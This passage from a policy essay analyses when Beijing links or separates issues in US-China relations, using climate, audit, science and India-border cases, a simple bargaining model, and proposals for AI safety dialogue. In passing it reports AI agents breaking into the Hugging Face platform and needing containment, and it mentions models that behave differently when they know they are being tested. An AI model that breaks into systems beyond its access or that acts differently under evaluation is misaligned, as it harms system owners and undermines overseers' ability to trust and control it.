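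Taiwan also affects the chip dispute through its role in supply chains, largely apart from diplomacy. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writing for DigiChina, notes that buying Nvidia's H200 chips would tie China's AI industry more closely to those supply chains. He thinks this may make the chips harder for Beijing to accept, since its leaders can excuse reliance on Nvidia as a temporary necessity but would find reliance on Taiwan more embarrassing.

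The lack of an explicit condition should not reassure American officials much. The Chinese summary of Wang's call with Kerry in September 2021 did not mention Taiwan either, but Beijing suspended climate talks eleven months later over Pelosi's visit there.

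## Cooperation that continued, and what explains the pattern

Between the oasis statement and the end of Biden's term, the US and Chinese governments made agreements on climate, auditing and science, and backed each other's UN resolutions on AI. Researchers from the two countries also kept talking about AI safety. These cases are evidence against Beijing's position, which, taken literally, leaves little room for new cooperation while relations are bad. Some cases are weaker evidence than others, because relations were sometimes improving at the time and some of the agreements required very little.

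### Agreements in bad years

The two governments issued the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) on November 10, ten weeks after Wang's warning to Kerry. They planned to cooperate on methane, clean electricity and illegal deforestation, and to set up a working group that would meet regularly. China said it would phase down coal use during its five-year plan for 2026–2030. Beijing also regained a reference to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which the Shanghai statement had left out in April.

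The Glasgow declaration was weaker than it looked, since it says only that the two sides "intend" to do most of what it lists. China published its promised methane plan in November 2023, a year late. Relations had also been improving since September. Biden telephoned Xi the week after the oasis statement, Meng Wanzhou flew home later that month, and the two presidents held a video summit five days after the declaration. A defender of Beijing's position could argue that the overall relationship was already improving when the two sides reached agreement. The declaration therefore disproves only the crudest version of the position, that the two countries can agree on nothing until relations are good.

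The audit agreement of August 2022 is much harder to reconcile with Beijing's position. American law requires a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Chinese authorities had obstructed those inspections for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar companies from American markets if their auditors could not be inspected for three years in a row. About 200 companies based in China faced possible delisting, according to *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

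On August 26, three weeks after Beijing announced its countermeasures over Pelosi's visit, China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It let the board choose which firms to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, read complete audit papers and question staff. The board's *China Agreement* (2022) called this "only a first step". American inspectors in Hong Kong spent much of that fall reading Chinese companies' audit files, while Beijing was still refusing to discuss methane. In December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

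Officials had probably settled most of the audit agreement's text before Pelosi landed. Beijing could still have put off the signing, and it had just canceled older and less intrusive arrangements. But it went ahead, and its securities regulator described the deal as made "in the spirit of reciprocity and mutual benefit", in a statement that appears in Moomoo's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Enter Into Audit Agreement*.

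The two UN resolutions of 2024 are weaker evidence. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among its 123 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither is binding, and Bloomberg (2024) called the second "largely symbolic".

At a press conference, Beijing's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and said China looked forward to more cooperation on AI. He then attacked a US Treasury rule, proposed ten days earlier, that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and called on Washington to lift what he called sanctions (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). His objections to American technology policy did not stop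 him from welcoming joint work on AI, but sixteen days later Beijing halted arms control consultations because of Taiwan.

The oldest of these arrangements is the science and technology agreement, which Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed in January 1979. It lapsed in August 2024 after a year of short extensions, and on December 13 the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). The renewal went ahead even though the Biden administration had tightened its chip controls again eleven days earlier and Beijing had responded by banning exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

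Washington was the reluctant side. The renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, still condemned it as an attempt to constrain the next administration. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* attributes all three main changes to American requests: work between governments only, protection for visiting scientists against arbitrary detention, and rules on sharing data. Beijing had understood the old agreement to support cooperation between universities too, but it accepted the narrower one, apparently because it preferred that to having no agreement.

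The renewal did not restore joint research to its earlier level. Neither government announced an end to such research, but Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy note in the CSIS commentary that joint American and Chinese publications have fallen since 2018, while China's research with the European Union has kept growing. They connect the fall with worsening relations and with the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that investigated scientists for hidden ties to China. They add that many National Institutes of Health grants no longer allow American scientists to share money with foreign partners.

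### Researchers and companies

Cooperation in AI research has held up better than contact between the governments. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been Americans' leading source of foreign co-authors since 2017, when it overtook Britain, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

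Companies sometimes cooperate when their government does not. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, China did not join the statement that other governments made, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the companies' safety pledges, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, one of Z.ai's open models helped to contain them, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The model was freely available, so it could be used without any diplomacy.

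Former officials and experts also meet in Track II dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. It met regularly in neutral countries through the pandemic and a change of American president, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it runs on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust.

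Some of these groups have reached quite specific conclusions. Scientists from both countries in the International Dialogues on AI Safety recommended "clear red lines" that would force developers to shut down any AI system that crossed them, according to a statement quoted in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Another group met in Beijing at the end of October 2025 to discuss chips and AI, and its recommendations appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

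Beijing's position concerns governments, so unofficial contacts do not contradict it. They suggest, however, that Beijing finds some contact useful even when it is unwilling to negotiate. Tsinghua is a state university, and the Chinese government could have ended its dialogue with Brookings at any time. Xiao Qian, a participant in the dialogue and deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told China Daily in January 2025 that the government "may not be ready to discuss this very directly right now". By September 2026 she was warning that researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some feared meeting would cause trouble with future travel.

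### The border dispute with India

In January 2021, the day after his remark about climate cooperation and greenhouse flowers, Zhao Lijian told reporters that China's border dispute with India "shall not be linked with the overall bilateral relations", according to The Hindu.

In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley in the Himalayas. At least 24 men died, the first deaths on the border since 1975. India responded by banning dozens of Chinese apps and restricting Chinese investment. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, set out India's position in a speech on the same day as Zhao's greenhouse remarks. He said that peace on the border "is the basis for development of relations in other domains" and that any development of ties had to rest on "mutual respect" (Ministry of External Affairs, India, *Keynote Address by External Affairs Minister at the 13th All India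 Conference*, 2021).

With India, Beijing held the opposite view all year. *Wang Yi Meets with Indian External Affairs Minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that in July, twelve days before he gave Wendy Sherman his three bottom lines, Wang told Jaishankar to put the border "in an appropriate position" and expand cooperation. The two met again on September 16, two weeks after the oasis statement. According to a second ministry summary, Wang hoped to move the border from "urgent dispute settlement to regular management and control", which is much how an American official might have described relationship guardrails.

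Jaishankar has made much the same argument about India's relations with China that Wang made to Kerry. That December, he said "you can't have a tense, high-friction border and have great relations" elsewhere, as quoted in Deccan Herald's *State of relationship will reflect state of border*. In August 2022, when Beijing suspended eight kinds of talks with Washington, he said that the state of the border would determine the state of the relationship, NDTV reported. He still called border stability a prerequisite for normal ties when he met Wang in Manila in July 2026, according to Open's *Border Stability Key for Normal India-China Ties*.

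Beijing could argue that its oasis statement and its advice to India are consistent, because cooperation on one issue may not survive a bad relationship even if one dispute need not spoil a relationship that could otherwise be good. But Taiwan is also a single issue, and Beijing says that mishandling it would endanger everything else. The oasis metaphor does not explain why a dispute over an island should decide a whole relationship when a border dispute that has killed soldiers on both sides should not.

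A better explanation is that each government links issues when it wants the other side to change something. After the Galwan clash, Chinese troops held positions that India wanted them to leave, and Beijing had little to gain from letting the border affect trade and investment. India had kept the border and trade apart for nearly three decades before the clash, writes Ashish Khanna, a graduate student at the University of Mumbai, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Can India Normalise Relations with China Without Border Stability?*. Over Taiwan and chips, Beijing wants Washington to stop what it is doing.

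India also applied linkage selectively. Its trade with China passed $100 billion for the first time in 2021, while Jaishankar said that normal relations were impossible. In October 2024 the two countries agreed on patrols at the last contested points, Xi met Prime Minister Narendra Modi two days later, and ties began to recover. India waited more than four years for that agreement and did not get everything it wanted, but it got more from linkage than Beijing did from suspending talks with Washington over Pelosi.

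### How the three arguments fare

The table sets the predictions of the causal, fairness and bargaining arguments against the evidence.

| Evidence | Causal | Fairness | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit agreement three weeks after the August 2022 suspensions | Against: it needed considerable trust | Against: Washington had demanded it under threat | For: about 200 listings were at stake |
| Halts within days or weeks of American acts over Taiwan | Against: too sudden | For | Mixed: the halts followed American acts, not the diplomatic calendar |
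| Suspension of legal assistance that China also wanted | Against: routine police work needs little public trust | For: Beijing accepted a loss in order to protest | Against |
| Talks resuming while arms sales continued | For, if the summits reflected a real improvement | Against | For, if Beijing wanted the summits |
| Gradual fall in joint research since 2018 | For, though American investigations played a part | Little bearing | Little bearing |
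| Opposite advice to India | Against | For, if one accepts that India was to blame | For |

The audit agreement is the most informative case because both sides' interests were clear beforehand. American law had put a known number of companies at risk, so there is evidence that Beijing valued the channel apart from its decision to keep it. Without such evidence, the bargaining argument can explain too much, because one can always say that Beijing must have valued whatever cooperation it kept.

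The two governments also made one fairly clear trade. At the Woodside summit in November 2023, China agreed to resume counternarcotics cooperation, and the United States took a Chinese police forensics institute off its export blacklist. Washington had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had complained that it could hardly help with fentanyl while the institute was under sanctions. The bargaining argument predicts this kind of exchange, in which a concession on one issue restarts talks on another, though someone who accepts the fairness argument could see the delisting as amends.

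The fairness argument explains the timing better. Beijing has usually halted talks soon after an American act that it considered wrong, even when it had little leverage, as with Austin in November 2024. Together, the two arguments fit most of the record. An American act prompts the halt, and Chinese interests largely determine which talks Beijing halts. Their relative weight may also vary by issue, since trade talks, unlike military talks, have been too valuable to halt in protest.

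The causal argument is weakest on the suspensions, but it describes fairly well what has happened to joint science, where contacts dwindled without any announcement. If AI safety research goes the same way, scientists will find that visas take longer and that their universities would prefer they not travel, but there will be no suspension to protest.

Poor preparation is enough to explain some failures. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, says in the Brookings discussion that the 2024 Geneva talks on AI were "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment agrees, saying that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. This was partly a disagreement about linkage, but more preparation would have revealed it before the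 talks.

Beijing can also bargain without stopping cooperation, by fulfilling its promises slowly so that it always has something left to withhold. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said China had learned not to fulfill a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." In AI, this approach would mean continuing to hold dialogue meetings while keeping an incident channel close to ready but never finished.

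### When suspending talks pays

An example with invented numbers shows why Beijing might suspend one channel and keep another. Suppose a channel is worth 4 to Beijing, and preventing an American step, such as an arms sale, is worth 30. If suspending the channel has a probability *p* of preventing that step, Beijing gains 30*p* on average and loses 4. Suspension is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 4/30, or about 13 percent. If the channel is worth 12, the threshold rises to 12/30, or 40 percent.

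Cancelled meetings have rarely stopped an arms sale, so Beijing would be rash to count on a 40 percent chance of stopping one. It could more easily believe it had a 13 percent chance. The 40 percent case roughly corresponds to the audit agreement, and the 13 percent case to a maritime safety meeting.

The example assumes that Beijing loses the channel's whole value, but its suspensions have been temporary. If Beijing expects to lose only a quarter of that value before talks resume, the loss falls from 4 to 1 and the threshold to about 3 percent. The example also leaves out domestic politics. If China's leaders would have lost 5 in standing at home by doing nothing about Pelosi's visit, suspending a channel worth 4 would have been worthwhile even with no chance of changing American policy.

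Concern for its reputation could make Beijing either more or less willing to suspend cooperation. A government that often suspends talks may find that its partners stop relying on them, which makes the next suspension less effective, while one that threatens and never acts loses credibility. Whether a suspension succeeds also depends on how much Washington values the channel. When both sides value a channel highly, Beijing loses more by cutting it but also gains unusually good leverage. Raising a channel's value therefore does not automatically protect it, and protects it most when the added value goes mainly to Beijing.

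### Keeping AI safety separate

The simplest American response is to keep insisting that AI safety is a separate matter. A September 2026 opinion column in Jewish World Review argued that talks on it "must be insulated" from the economic contest, because existential risks should not be used as leverage. Singer rejects both a grand bargain and any deal trading chips for safety commitments, but he wants talks on narrow risks to go ahead. "There will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment before the Beijing summit in May.

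The case for separating single issues from the overall relationship is that both countries face some of the same dangers, however poor their relations. Terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen would threaten Shanghai as much as Chicago. The United States set a good precedent in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that this was possible because both sides clearly benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

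Xiao partly supports this approach. She wants practical cooperation alongside competition, and thinks the main obstacles to it are political rather than technical. But she adds that official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that both governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. This is a much smaller demand than Wang made of Kerry, since it concerns timing rather than the whole of American policy. Washington did not meet this demand in November 2026, when its new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

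Keeping single issues separate from the overall relationship works only if both governments agree to it. Washington can decide not to link AI safety to other disputes, but Beijing may still link them. Washington has also narrowed its own scientific cooperation with China because of the general rivalry, and it postponed Blinken's trip to Beijing in February 2023 after a Chinese surveillance balloon entered US airspace. American officials would be more convincing if they could say which talks they would continue after a Chinese provocation.

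### Accepting linkage

Washington could instead accept that issues are connected and bargain openly. This worked at Woodside, where a limited concession helped restart work on fentanyl. American negotiators would also no longer have to claim that export controls are never negotiable, which has not been true since 2025.

Not all Chinese scholars ask for this kind of bargain. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocity within AI safety, with each side sharing incident reports and testing methods. In comments collected by aisafetychina, she said that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Washington could meet this condition of equal treatment without selling any chips.

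Trading chips for safety commitments would be a much worse bargain, because China could use the chips immediately while the United States would struggle to check whether Chinese developers were keeping those commitments. Singer's objection therefore seems right, though he is more hopeful about talks than most American hawks.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he would have the United States use linkage itself, pairing a narrow safety dialogue with tighter export controls so that it could develop its own rules from a position of strength and then press China to adopt them. The AI company Anthropic also supports tighter controls, though it competes with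 the Chinese developers they would slow down.

McGuire's plan has the advantage of not depending on Chinese goodwill, but it assumes a lasting American lead. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent early in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A few points on a benchmark can represent several months of progress, so the lead may be larger than the scores suggest. It also seems optimistic to expect Beijing to adopt American rules in response to controls that it regards as an attempt to hold China back.

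### Technical channels that are costly to cut

The third approach is to build modest technical channels that cost little to run and give Beijing something it would lose by cutting them. Xiao proposes emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a technical working group that meets regularly. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests comparing ways to test models that behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. He and Chan spoke at the Brookings event that China Daily covered. MacCarthy and Schonander also prefer technical exchange to anything resembling arms control in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (2026).

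The choice of technical topic matters because some safety research also makes models more capable, and some would reveal secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared protocols and methods for verifying what an AI developer has done are relatively suitable for cooperation. Tests for dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge are riskier, since the questions themselves may be sensitive. According to a rough rule in a July 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary.

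One serious objection is that technical channels still need political permission, as Chan himself says. He thinks it matters to have "that kind of green light from the top in China", but a leader who gives permission can also withdraw it. The second objection is that low-level technical talks have a poor record when relations deteriorate. Beijing canceled the maritime safety meetings in 2022 even though they were small, practical and useful to both navies.

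Channels that cost little to maintain are usually easy to cut. A list of telephone numbers costs almost nothing, but Beijing would not miss it much until it needed one. To make Beijing reluctant to cut a channel, the United States would have to use it to provide something Beijing regularly wants. Warnings about security flaws are the most obvious candidate, because Chinese officials worry that American models will find weaknesses in China's networks first. An exchange of such warnings could be worth 12 to Beijing, compared with 4 for a list of contacts.

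That would be uncomfortable for Washington, because every warning that helps a Chinese bank fix its software also removes a flaw that American intelligence might have used. Officials would also have to keep sending the warnings during disputes, when Congress would be least willing to allow it. But Beijing has repeatedly shown that it will suspend channels that give it nothing it would miss.
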